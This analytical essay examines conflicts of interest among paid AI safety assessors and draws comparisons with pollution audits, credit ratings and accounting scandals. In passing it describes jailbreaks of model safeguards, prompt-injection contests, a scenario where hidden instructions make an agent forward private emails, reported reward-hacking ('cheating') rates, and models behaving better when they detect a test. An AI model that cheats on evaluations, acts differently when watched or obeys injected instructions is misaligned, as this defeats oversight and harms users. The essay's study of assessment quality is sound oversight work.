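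None of this shows that a commercial interest affected the result. A configuration error is an ordinary explanation for the missing check. Transformer acknowledged that the updated safeguards might be robust and that OpenAI also monitors requests and bans suspicious accounts, but objected that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. OpenAI launched the model even though the institute, which did not depend on OpenAI's fees, could not finish its work.

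Brundage and colleagues recommend that assessors state the conditions under which a finding holds and treat it as expired when those conditions change. Under that rule, the institute's jailbreak would be a finding about an earlier configuration, and the institute would have no finding about the final one.

OpenAI described its safeguard testing for the later GPT-5.6 as more intensive than for any earlier release. It used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, and planned to keep testing after launch. A longer search addresses part of the weakness in the GPT-5.5 evidence because it is more likely to find new attacks, but it does not replace a check by someone outside the company.

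### Selling the remedy

A vendor that reports a weakness can profit by selling protection against it, which gives it a reason to choose a strict threshold, a frightening scenario or strong wording. In March 2026 Gray Swan reported the results of its prompt-injection contest under the headline "Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know." and added that "no model came out clean". The statement is true, but a model had to resist every attack to come out clean, and the models faced an average of about 21,000 attacks each.

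The same score can also serve both kinds of customer. OpenAI can fairly advertise GPT-6.2 Astra's cheating rate as the lowest on the tracker. With equal fairness, a bank that has just chosen that model can conclude from Gray Swan's warning about small rates, quoted by TechRadar, that it may still need a monitor.

The number of attempts matters even more, since the tracker's scores allow 15 for prompt injection but only one for chemical and biological weapons. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, GPT-6.2 Astra's 2.9% for biological weapons would rise to about 36% over 15 attempts. The true figure is probably lower because real attempts resemble one another, but whether a reader finds the result reassuring could still depend on whether the score allows one attempt or 15.

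This difference in method fits both of Gray Swan's commercial interests. Gray Swan used the measure that produces higher numbers for prompt injection, which banks buy monitors to guard against, and the measure that produces lower numbers for weapons, which matter more to developers. There is also an innocent explanation, since an attacker can easily plant the same kind of instruction in many documents, while someone who keeps asking a chatbot about weapons may lose their account. Gray Swan also reported that weapons safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, so it did not hide the problem. It could settle the matter by publishing both measures for both hazards.

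Insurance might tie a vendor's assessments even more closely to its sales. Gray Swan's founders described to Latent Space how an insurer could use Shade or Arena to assess a company's AI systems. If the insurer found the systems too risky to cover, the company could install safeguards such as Cygnal. One founder stressed that the arrangement was hypothetical and that Gray Swan should not be the only provider. If it were, the same vendor would give the customer a bad risk rating and offer to improve it. The vendor might then test whether its own product had reduced the risk, which is another case of self-review.

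Some of Gray Swan's public statements go against its commercial interest in alarming customers. In one contest, attackers could either trick a person with phishing or plant instructions for an AI agent that was browsing the web. Skilled attackers fooled the people 60% to 70% of the time, while a couple of the models fell for only a handful of attacks. A founder told Latent Space that he had not expected AI models to be that robust yet. The founders also said that Shade had found ways to break OpenClaw, an agent that can operate a user's computer, in every scenario they had collected. But they acknowledged that Cygnal, which Gray Swan sells, did not yet protect against everything OpenClaw could do. A bank would also need ordinary security measures, such as limits on the data an agent can reach.

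Strong language is weak evidence of a sales motive, because nonprofits can use it too. FAR.AI, a nonprofit, called its own results "very alarming" in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

### Ranking clients against non-clients

A vendor that ranks developers can favor those that pay it. It can also gain from ranking everyone fairly, since a developer near the bottom has a reason to buy testing or hardening. In iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Kolter hopes that the tracker will start a "race to the top" on safety. If it does, Gray Swan will have services to sell to the competing developers.

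The vendor could favour a client by choosing hazards that the client handles well. It could also time its tests to help the client, for example by waiting for the client's new model while testing a competitor's old one. Clients would then rank near the top, but an honest ranking could look the same if the developers that take safety most seriously also buy the most testing.

The tracker offers only a rough check. The open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot cheated more than the leaders, and none of the three developers is on the published customer lists. Nvidia's and Moonshot's models also did badly on prompt injection. These results could reflect favouritism towards customers, or open-weight models may be easier to manipulate. Two facts count against favouritism. Customers' models had the two worst cheating scores, and Nvidia is Gray Swan's partner on most of the benchmarks. Strong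 results for a customer's open-weight model, or weak ones for a non-customer's closed model, would help separate the two explanations.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* provides a comparison from outside Gray Swan. In summer 2026, FAR.AI tested four models' safeguards against dangerous misuse under identical conditions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. FAR.AI broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, and Grok's weakest area cost $24 to break.

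These results broadly agree with the tracker, on which GPT-6.2 Astra resisted requests for help with weapons better than Gemini 4 Neon did. FAR.AI tested older models and did not measure reward hacking, so its results cannot confirm the tracker's scores for that behavior. FAR.AI also has ties to the industry, since the Future of Life Institute lists both it and Gray Swan as outside testers for one developer. Still, the agreement makes it less likely that Gray Swan invented the gap between OpenAI and Google on misuse.

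Gray Swan says it publishes every tracker result and keeps models anonymous in Arena. Anonymity makes it harder for contestants to go easy on a particular developer, but it does not limit the staff who choose the benchmarks. Outsiders also cannot confirm that Gray Swan publishes every result, because they would not know about a test it withheld.

### Knowing a developer's flaws

A vendor that tests unreleased models learns of weaknesses that its other customers would pay to know about. Suppose the vendor finds in March that hidden instructions can make a developer's new model forward private emails. The developer requires confidentiality while it works on a fix, but launches the model in April before the fix is ready. A bank then asks the vendor whether the model is safe enough to handle its customers' emails.

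If the vendor answers fully, it breaks its agreement and may help attackers. If it reassures the bank, it misleads a customer to protect a contract. It could also train its monitor to block the attack and advise the bank to buy the monitor, without explaining why. The bank would be safer, but it would have paid for protection against a flaw it didn't know about. A bank that didn't buy the monitor would stay exposed. The vendor could decline to advise on any model it has tested in confidence, but it would lose business.

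Here, the conflict of interest mostly affects when the vendor publishes. A vendor that depends on the developer for income may accept a long delay, while one with a monitor to sell may want to publish as soon as the monitor blocks the attack. Outsiders would see almost no sign of either. The best clue might be a monitor that already blocks an attack when it is first described publicly, but a good monitor could do that even if the vendor hadn't known about the attack.

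Gray Swan's founders told Latent Space that companies do not always publicise successful prompt injections. They said they knew of cases that had caused real damage, and that some customers had come to them because of such cases. This shows that the company has information about risk that most buyers lack, but it does not show that the company has misused a developer's secrets.

The tracker does not show which flaws Gray Swan knows about and has not disclosed. Gray Swan has published poor scores for its customers, so it does not keep all bad news about them private, but a score is much less specific than a description of a flaw. Brundage and colleagues similarly say that public information rarely shows whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding.

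### When leniency pays

The two businesses can give a vendor opposing incentives. Suppose a vendor has found serious faults in a developer's model and must choose between a harsh report and a lenient one. A harsh report would bring in monitoring sales worth *g*, but it has a probability *p* of losing the developer's contract, which is worth *V*. The vendor's expected gain from a harsh report is then *g* − *pV*, so it should expect to lose money if *pV* is larger than *g*.

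A lenient report keeps the contract, but someone may expose it. If the chance of that is *d* and the cost to the vendor is *L*, the expected result is −*dL*. Leniency pays when −*dL* is greater than *g* − *pV*, or, rearranged, when

*dL* < *pV* − *g*.

With invented figures of *p* = 0.3, *V* = $6 million, *d* = 0.1 and *L* = $10 million, the expected loss from exposure (*dL*) is $1 million and the expected loss from a harsh report (*pV*) is $1.8 million. Without monitoring sales, leniency is therefore more profitable for the vendor. If a harsh report brings in $1 million of monitoring sales, its net expected loss falls to $0.8 million, and it becomes the more profitable choice. The two choices are equally profitable when these sales are $0.8 million.

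| Vendor's choice (invented figures) | Expected contract loss | Expected cost of exposure | Monitoring sales | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient report | $0 | $1.0m | $0 | −$1.0m |
| Harsh report, no monitoring sales | $1.8m | $0 | $0 | −$1.8m |
| Harsh report with monitoring sales | $1.8m | $0 | $1.0m | −$0.8m |
| Lenient report, plus general warnings about AI | $0 | $1.0m | $0.7m | −$0.3m |

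In the last row, the vendor pleases both customers by being lenient about the developer's model while warning businesses that AI agents in general are dangerous. A general warning doesn't embarrass any particular developer, so it puts no contract at risk. If it brings in $0.7 million of sales, the vendor earns more this way than from either a lenient report alone or a harsh one. Link's statement that every AI deployment is "an open attack surface until proven otherwise" is such a warning. The tracker is different because it gives poor scores to named customers.

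In this example the monitoring business makes the vendor more honest, because the faults are real. If the model were sound, a favourable report would be accurate, and the vendor would gain from exaggerating only if monitoring sales exceeded $1.8 million plus the expected cost of getting caught. A large enough monitoring business could exceed that amount, so the two incentives do not reliably cancel out. Readers who know only that a vendor has both kinds of customer cannot tell which way its findings are likely to be biased.

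The calculation also treats the vendor as a single person weighing sums of money, but an engineer might grade a borderline answer generously without thinking about the contract. And *p* varies with the kind of report. It may be close to zero for a private list of faults, which the developer wants, and much higher for a harsh public verdict a week before launch.

### The vendors' best reply

Vendors can answer that this combination of businesses makes them better testers. Gray Swan's founders told Latent Space that ordinary frontier models are bad at attacking other models, largely because safety training makes them refuse. A good automated attacker needs special training on large amounts of attack data from skilled people. Gray Swan gets that data from Arena. The founders said that Shade now finds more ways to break models than human contestants do in a fixed time, and that the same data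 makes Cygnal effective. An assessor with no commercial ties but weak attacks might sincerely report that a dangerous model is safe, and that mistake could do more harm than a skilled vendor's slight leniency.

This is a good reason to let the people who collect attacks also build defences, but a weaker reason to let them certify the results. A vendor could share its attack data with a separate assessor, or help a developer repair a model and leave the final test to someone else. Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute already share some of this work by jointly maintaining the benchmark used for Mythos Preview.

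Vendors can also point to their reputation. Gray Swan sells to several competing developers and uses their trust to win other customers, so one exposed favour could cost it far more than the contract it protected. This makes *L* larger in the calculation. If exposure cost $40 million instead of $10 million, and its chance stayed at 10%, the expected loss would be $4 million, and honest reporting would be more profitable even without monitoring sales.

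But the deterrent depends on the chance of exposure as well as its cost. With *L* at $40 million and no monitoring sales, leniency would pay again if that chance fell below 4.5%. Private test items and confidential reports keep the chance low, and developers may replace a model before anyone can check an old claim about it. Tests by other assessors raise the chance. The UK institute needed six hours to defeat an early version of GPT-5.5's safeguards, so a second team can expose a weak safeguard quickly if the developer gives the team the version the public will use.

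## What other industries show about paid assessors

An assessor with a reason to slant a finding may still report honestly. Researchers have tested how often paid assessors slant findings in industries where they can check the paid finding against another, such as a second measurement of the same factory chimney or a second rating of the same bond. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where economists changed how auditors got their work and pay, then measured the results. The evidence from credit ratings and company accounts is weaker because researchers could only study arrangements others had chosen.

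### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat began requiring highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the waste water and boiler smoke, and reports to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. An audit firm may audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator can decertify auditors who file false reports. Despite these rules, the regulator considered the audits too inaccurate to use and barely reviewed them.

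The low price of audits was another warning sign. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000 rupees. Auditors who charged so little were probably skipping some measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly placed 233 plants in a reformed system and left 240 in the old one.

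In the reformed system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so a plant could not choose a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one. They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits, called back-checks, to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the original visit. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the least accurate quarter earned 35,000, and the rest earned 40,000.

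Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at plants in the old system, without warning the auditors. The law limits dust in boiler smoke to 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. The colleges' readings did not bunch there, as they would have if the plants had cleaned their smoke just enough to comply.

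| Share of readings | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Dust at 75–100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust at 75–100% of the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants: falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

The colleges also found more very low dust readings than the auditors did. Auditors were therefore making some clean plants look dirtier than they were, which did not benefit those plants. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a number just under the limit was cheaper than measuring properly, so some of the inaccuracy came from saving effort, which a low fee encourages.

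The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both the old and new systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year, so the researchers could compare the same firm's reports under each. Under the new terms, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit. The improvement therefore didn't depend on attracting more honest auditors.

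About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also lower at plants in the reformed system than at the others, by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This is probably because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was only slightly over. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system also account for part of the estimate, which falls to 0.11 when the researchers cap the top 1% of readings.

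The researchers cannot say how much each part of the reform contributed, because they introduced the first three together and had too few plants to test them separately. Some parts would also do little alone. If a central fund paid the auditors but plants still chose them, a reputation for leniency would still win work. Without back-checks, auditors might take higher pay and report no more accurately. The accuracy bonus started a year later, and reported pollution in the reformed system then rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. This suggests that the bonus helped, but other things could have changed between the two years. Anyone who adopted only central payment could not expect the full 80% reduction.

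AI vendors resemble the auditors in the old system in that the developer usually chooses and pays them, and nobody routinely repeats their tests. But the 29% figure is not an estimate of how often AI assessors mislead, because Gujarat's plants gained little from an honest audit, while developers often pay red teams to find faults they can fix.

Pollution is also easier to define than AI safety. The regulator set a numerical limit and a standard way of measuring, so competent teams should get similar results. Red teams can get very different results from the same model because some have better attacks, so a team that finds fewer problems is not necessarily being lenient. In one respect, though, an AI model is easier to check than a factory, because a developer can give a second team an exact copy of the model and its safeguards, while a factory's emissions change from day to day.

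Gujarat's auditors scheduled their visits in advance, so a plant could turn on its cleaning equipment just for the day. An AI model that behaves better when it detects a test creates a similar problem, and unannounced tests would not solve it if the model could still detect them.

Gujarat also had more assessors and stronger penalties than AI assessment has. Forty-two audit firms took part in the first year, and most of the plants were textile factories that needed much the same measurements. Few AI assessors can run specialised tests, such as whether a model helps with biological weapons, so a lottery might choose between only two or three of them. A dishonest auditor in Gujarat risked losing its certificate, and a plant risked losing its electricity. AI assessors have no such certificate to lose, and a bad result does not by itself stop a developer from releasing a model.

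Duflo and colleagues expect reputation to work better in markets with a few large assessors than it did in Gujarat. This gives some support to vendors who say they have too much to lose if they are caught misreporting. But Duflo and colleagues add that, judging by recent American history, even very concentrated markets do not keep reporting reliable without regulatory oversight.

### Credit ratings before and after 1974

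A credit rating is an estimate of how likely a borrower is to repay its debt. Rating agencies once made their money by selling ratings to investors. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds it rated, and its main rival, Standard & Poor's (S&P), did the same for corporate bonds in July 1974. During the four years in between, S&P still relied on investors for its revenue from corporate bond ratings.

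Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used that gap to test whether who paid affected the ratings. Moody's rated the same bonds as S&P and did not change how it charged in 1974, so if S&P's ratings rose after that year only because companies had become safer, Moody's ratings should have risen too.

The researchers studied bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before the switch, S&P rated a bond lower on average than Moody's did. Afterwards, the difference disappeared because S&P's ratings rose. In a 2011 summary of the work, Jiang and colleagues put the average increase at about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. Higher ratings let companies borrow at lower interest rates, and the increase was worth about 0.1 percentage points, or $51,000 a year for an average issuer at 1974 prices.

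S&P's ratings rose only for bonds with higher expected fees, where an agency has more to gain from a generous rating, or lower credit quality, where the issuer has more reason to want one. If S&P had adopted a more generous method for everyone, its other ratings should have risen too.

The comparison with Moody's does not show which ratings were right, however, and S&P may have been too harsh before 1974. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines this possibility using the companies' later results. After agencies began charging issuers, their ratings predicted defaults more accurately and earlier, relative to those of agencies that charged investors. Companies with the more optimistic ratings also later earned higher profits. The proposed explanation is that a contract with the issuer gives the agency access to private information.

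Both accounts could be partly true, since an agency could use private information to rank bonds more accurately and still rate some too high. Private information may also matter most for weak borrowers, so the rise in their ratings fits either explanation. The link with fees is harder to explain by better information alone, although an agency might analyse a bond more thoroughly when the fee is larger.

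Studies of more recent ratings also suggest that money affects them. As Duflo and colleagues recount, Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that charged issuers and one that charged investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams at a single agency that worked on collateralised debt obligations, securities built from pools of loans and other debts. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued ratings, and the size of their disagreement predicted later downgrades. An assessor's staff may therefore know more about a risk than the assessor publishes.

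AI vendors face the same trade-off, because the contracts that pay them also give them access to unreleased models. As with the bond ratings, a vendor's findings could be too favourable on average and still be the best available guide to which model is safer. Such findings might serve a bank well when it is choosing between two models, but a regulator deciding whether either is safe enough to release would need an accurate estimate of the absolute risk.

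Rating agencies use a common scale, and a bond is eventually repaid or defaults, so with enough bonds researchers can see which agency judged better. AI assessors have no shared scale. Ordinary failures such as prompt injection may be frequent enough to check a vendor's predictions, but the worst harms that assessors look for are too rare for such a check.

A large rating agency also has many more clients than an AI vendor, so losing one bond issuer would probably hurt S&P less than losing one developer would hurt Gray Swan. S&P's ratings rose anyway, so having many clients does not seem to be enough to protect an assessor's judgement. Rating agencies and AI vendors are more alike on liability, because American courts have often treated ratings as opinions protected by free-speech law.

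### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after overstating its profits and hiding debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had charged it $25 million for the 2000 audit and another $27 million for consulting and other work that year. The case became the standard example of an auditor compromised by selling other services to its client, and it led Congress to restrict such sales.

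Rick Antle, an accounting professor at Yale, told the Los Angeles Times in January 2002 that there was not yet enough information to tell whether the fees had affected the audit. He also described the dilemma of auditors, who lose a client if they refuse it too often but could go to prison if they agree to everything.

The effect of the consulting fees is also hard to separate from that of the audit fee, because an auditor with no consulting contract would still have had $25 million a year to lose. The combined fees of $52 million were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole hardly depended on Enron. The Houston partners who handled the account had much more at stake. Similarly, the team at a vendor that serves one developer could depend on that developer more than the company's accounts suggest.

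The risk of losing its business did not prevent Andersen's failed audit of Enron. In June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and almost all its staff. One exposed scandal could also end an AI vendor's business, but investors who relied on a negligent audit have a better-established route to compensation than a bank that relied on a red-teaming result in a system card.

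Researchers have to compare many companies to find out whether selling consulting makes audits worse. One collapse is not enough evidence, because many auditors sold consulting to clients whose accounts proved sound.

### Side services and the quality of audits

Selling other services to an audit client could make the audit better or worse. An accountant who has advised a company on its taxes knows the business better and may spot errors that a stranger would miss. But the accountant also has more income to protect and may have to review their own advice.

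Outsiders can't observe the quality of an audit directly, so researchers use indirect signs. *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management*, by Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, used fee disclosures that American companies filed in early 2001. Companies that bought more non-audit services were more likely to just meet or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts. They also had larger discretionary accruals, which are accounting adjustments that depend on managers' judgement, such as estimates of how many customers will not pay. Companies that paid higher audit fees showed the opposite pattern. These results are roughly what we would expect if auditors were giving way to clients. But companies that bought more non-audit services may have differed in other ways, and the researchers found no link with other profit targets.

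Ashbaugh and colleagues (2003) confirmed only part of this result. They too linked non-audit fees to larger accruals overall, but not to accruals that raised profits, the kind that would make a company's accounts look better. They also found no link between these fees and meeting analysts' forecasts.

DeFond and colleagues (2002) studied auditors' decisions about going-concern warnings, which auditors should issue when a company may not survive the coming year. Clients dislike these warnings because they make it harder to raise money, so a compromised auditor might withhold one. The researchers found no significant link between non-audit fees and the warnings that American auditors issued.

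*The Impact of Auditor-Provided Non-Audit Services on Audit Quality* (Quick, Sánchez Toledano and Sánchez Toledano, 2023) is the broadest recent review, covering 124 studies published between 1985 and 2022. Of the 19 studies it lists on going-concern warnings, ten found no significant effect and four found harm. In the other five, the result depended on the service, the auditor or the period. The pattern is similar for other measures, although most British studies did find harm. The reviewers conclude that the evidence does not clearly show that non-audit services make audits worse. They add that journals are less likely to publish studies that find no effect, so the true link may be even weaker than the published studies suggest.

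Most of the studies in the review found that investors and lenders trusted an audit less when the auditor earned more from side services. For example, shareholders were more likely to vote against keeping the auditor. In IESBA's terms, side services seem to harm independence in appearance more consistently than independence of mind. AI safety vendors could lose readers' trust in the same way, which would make their findings less useful even if every finding were accurate.

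These results do not prove that side services have no effect on an auditor's judgement. Quick and colleagues point out that the studies measure only the net effect. If consulting made auditors better at finding errors but less willing to report them, the two changes could cancel out. The measures are also crude. The best public sign of a poor audit is a restatement, in which a company corrects accounts that its auditor had approved, but restatements are rare.

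The type of service matters too. Several studies linked tax advice to better audits. De Simone and colleagues (2015) found that American companies that bought tax services from their auditor were less likely to disclose a serious weakness in their internal controls. The researchers traced this to companies fixing their controls sooner, although fewer disclosures could also look like a cover-up. Similarly, a vendor's good score for a model it hardened could reflect either a safer model or a lenient assessment.

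Most of this research concerns services that auditors sell to the companies they audit. The equivalent for an AI vendor is hardening a developer's model, whereas runtime monitoring earns money mainly from other businesses. Lisic and colleagues (2019) come closer to the monitoring case because they counted all of an audit firm's non-audit income, including income from companies it did not audit. Before the post-Enron reforms, firms with more of this income had clients with more restatements, but the link disappeared afterwards. One possible reason for the earlier link is that consulting distracted the firms from auditing. None of this research tests whether an assessor exaggerates problems to sell a remedy to someone else, which is the particular risk with monitoring.

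The lack of a clear effect in accounting is only mildly reassuring about AI. Auditors work to detailed standards, hold licences, face lawsuits and usually have many clients. Side services may do little harm in accounting because of these restraints, few of which apply to AI vendors. Still, the evidence counts against assuming that a vendor's test is worthless because the vendor also sells hardening.

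### Measurements of AI assessors

No published study appears to have measured whether AI assessors report differently depending on who pays them. The closest evidence comes from the few cases where two assessors examined similar things, as FAR.AI and Gray Swan did with safeguards against misuse. These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of payment because the assessors also used different methods and tested different models.

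Researchers could borrow the Gujarat method of comparing the same assessor's work under different payment arrangements. Developers pay for Gray Swan's private tests, while Gray Swan says it funds the Frontier Hazard Tracker itself. If developers released the private transcripts, outside experts could regrade a random sample from both sources without knowing who had paid. If the experts agreed with Gray Swan's grades on the tracker but rated many more failures in the private tests as serious than Gray Swan had, that would suggest leniency towards paying clients. One large test can produce hundreds of transcripts, so the study could be done with only a few developers, though the small number would limit how far the result applied to others.

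Regrading would catch only lenient grading of the attacks a vendor had tried. It would miss a vendor that left out its strongest attacks, or a developer that kept a weak area out of the contract. To detect either omission, a second team would have to attack the same version of the model with its own methods and no restrictions on what it could test.

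## Equity, board seats, acquisitions and job moves

Developers and assessors have ties other than fees. An assessor's founder may sit on a developer's board, or a competing developer may own some of the assessor's shares. The assessor's owners may hope to sell it to a developer, and its staff may have worked for one or want to. Outsiders can document many of these ties because companies often announce investments and appointments, even when they keep contracts private. Showing that a tie changed a finding is much harder, and the critics in the cases below do not identify any finding that changed.

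### A founder on a customer's board

Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, has sat on the board of OpenAI, Gray Swan's first customer, since 2024. According to Forbes, OpenAI used Gray Swan's technology to jailbreak its o1 models and see whether they would produce violent content and malicious code. OpenAI's announcement of his appointment described him as "Chief Technical Advisor" at Gray Swan, a title that discloses a connection but suggests a looser one than co-founding the company.

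In September 2024 Kolter became chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had led an earlier version of the committee, and Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI seemed to have removed him because of concerns about conflicts of interest. A year later OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, and promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that it would put safety ahead of financial considerations. Fortune (2025) reported that Kolter would sit only on the Foundation's board, but could attend all the corporation's board meetings and see information about its safety decisions.

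Kolter still chaired the committee in September 2026. The OpenAI Foundation described the committee at that time as governing safety and security practices across all of OpenAI. Forbes reports that he oversees major model launches as chair.

This creates a self-review threat, because Kolter chairs the committee that oversees OpenAI's launches and is also chief scientist of Gray Swan. If OpenAI supports a launch with evidence from Gray Swan, he might find it hard to tell the committee that the tests were too weak. He also has reason to favour more outside testing, which his company sells, and to avoid a public ranking that embarrasses OpenAI. Founders normally own shares, and each 1% of Gray Swan is worth $2 million at its $200 million valuation, but Forbes does not report his stake.

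The committee also deals with other assessors. Transluce, a nonprofit, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it can take disputes over access or redactions to the committee, which will also receive its complete findings. Kolter could therefore help settle a dispute between OpenAI, a Gray Swan customer, and another testing organisation. Transluce calls the committee independent, which may fairly describe its relationship with OpenAI's managers, but Kolter has a commercial interest of his own.

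The usual remedy is recusal, which means staying out of decisions that affect one's other interests. When the Foundation appointed the researcher Paul Christiano to its board and the committee, it said that in his job as an adviser to the US government he would recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. The announcement has no similar note about Kolter, but this is only weak evidence that he has no recusal arrangement, since the announcement was about Christiano and OpenAI may have described an arrangement for Kolter elsewhere.

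Recusal would also keep Kolter out of many of the committee's most important decisions if Gray Swan supplied evidence for most major launches. The other members Fortune listed in 2024 were the chief executive of Quora, a retired general and a former Sony lawyer, none of whom had Kolter's background in machine learning research. Christiano has a similar background, so the committee could now more easily ask someone else to judge Gray Swan's work.

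Gray Swan's public results show little sign that Kolter's position has helped OpenAI. OpenAI's models led the Frontier Hazard Tracker on cheating but not on prompt injection, Gray Swan's main specialty. The tracker cannot show whether the committee treats Gray Swan's private reports differently from those of other assessors.

### A stake in the market a law would create

An assessor's owner can also have an interest in a law that would increase demand for assessments. Dan Hendrycks ran the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047. The California bill would have required outside audits of large AI models, and Hendrycks testified for it on July 2, 2024. Two weeks later, Gray Swan launched publicly, and its website listed him as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor".

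Within days, Brandon Gorrell (2024) argued in the online publication Pirate Wires that Hendrycks could profit from a market he was helping to create. Gorrell alleged that the lobbying arm had effectively written the bill. Nathan Calvin, one of its lawyers, had earlier said that it gave technical advice and that the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, and his staff made the final decisions. Gorrell originally reported that a new state agency could designate the auditors, but the article's editor later corrected this. The correction matters because a place on an official list would have been worth more to Gray Swan than the right to compete for work.

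Hendrycks replied that the audits would be like an accounting firm's, checking whether a developer had done what it promised and not whether its tests were good enough. He said Gray Swan did not plan to offer them. Gorrell countered that an accounting firm would still need test results to inspect, and that developers might buy Gray Swan's attack software, Shade, to produce them. Both could be right, since the bill might have increased Gray Swan's sales without making it an auditor.

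On July 25, nine days after its launch, Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. The company took no position on the bill and promised not to design products for its audit requirements. Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to Hendrycks, estimated that he gave away about $20 million in AI company equity.

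After the divestment, he could no longer profit from Gray Swan's shares. He decided to divest before anyone knew whether the bill would become law, so it was a real sacrifice if the company's prospects depended on the bill. Neither owning the stake nor giving it up shows what motivated the work he did while he held it. His nonprofit already campaigned on the dangers of AI, which gave him an obvious motive other than the stake.

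Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. By May 2026, Gray Swan reportedly had seven frontier developers as customers, so it found a market without the bill, although the bill might have made that market larger.

Hendrycks has continued to advise companies without taking equity. Goldman (2024) reported in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* that he received $1 a year from xAI and $12 a year from Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. The Observer (2025) gave the same figures. An adviser without equity can still care about a company's success or value the access, but does not gain financially when its share price rises.

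### An investor that competes with the client

Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, has invested in Goodfire, the interpretability company that now works inside OpenAI. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Anthropic as a participant in the $50 million round of April 2025. According to Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire's $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025), this was Anthropic's first direct investment in another company. Menlo led the round, and one of its partners joined Goodfire's board. Menlo had already invested in Goodfire through a fund it runs with Anthropic.

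OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, describes Goodfire and three other organisations as evaluating its models and safeguards independently. Bak-Coleman raised Anthropic's investment in Goodfire in his critique of AEF-1, but noted that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

Anthropic's direct stake in Goodfire is probably small. It reportedly invested $1 million, or 2% of the money in that round. The round's investors together bought part of Goodfire, so Anthropic's $1 million must have bought less than 2% of the company. According to Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, the company later raised another $150 million, which probably reduced Anthropic's share further. Anthropic may own more through its fund with Menlo, but the $1 million alone is unlikely to give it much influence.

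Unlike a client's fees, an investment from the client's competitor could make an assessor too harsh. Goodfire might please Anthropic, its investor, by reporting that OpenAI's models were badly aligned. But ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's work, and they could check an exaggerated finding against their own data. People outside OpenAI would be less able to check anything Goodfire published.

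Confidentiality may be the more practical concern. Goodfire's researchers will learn how OpenAI trains its models, and Anthropic would find that information valuable. There is no public evidence that Goodfire has shared any of it. Goodfire and Menlo had both announced the investment, so OpenAI could have known about it before giving Goodfire access.

Assessors can also share an investor. Wing Venture Capital, which owns part of Gray Swan, also invested in Goodfire in 2025 and 2026. Wing therefore gains if developers buy more outside testing, but it has no obvious reason to want either company to assess OpenAI too favorably.

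### Selling the company to a developer

OpenAI agreed in March 2026 to buy Promptfoo, which makes software that businesses use to test their AI applications. The companies did not disclose the price, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026). Promptfoo began in 2024 as free, open-source software for comparing prompts and models, and later added a commercial product that looks for weaknesses such as prompt injection and data leaks. *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, by Webster and D'Angelo, reported that more than 350,000 developers had used Promptfoo, along with teams at over a quarter of the 500 largest American companies.

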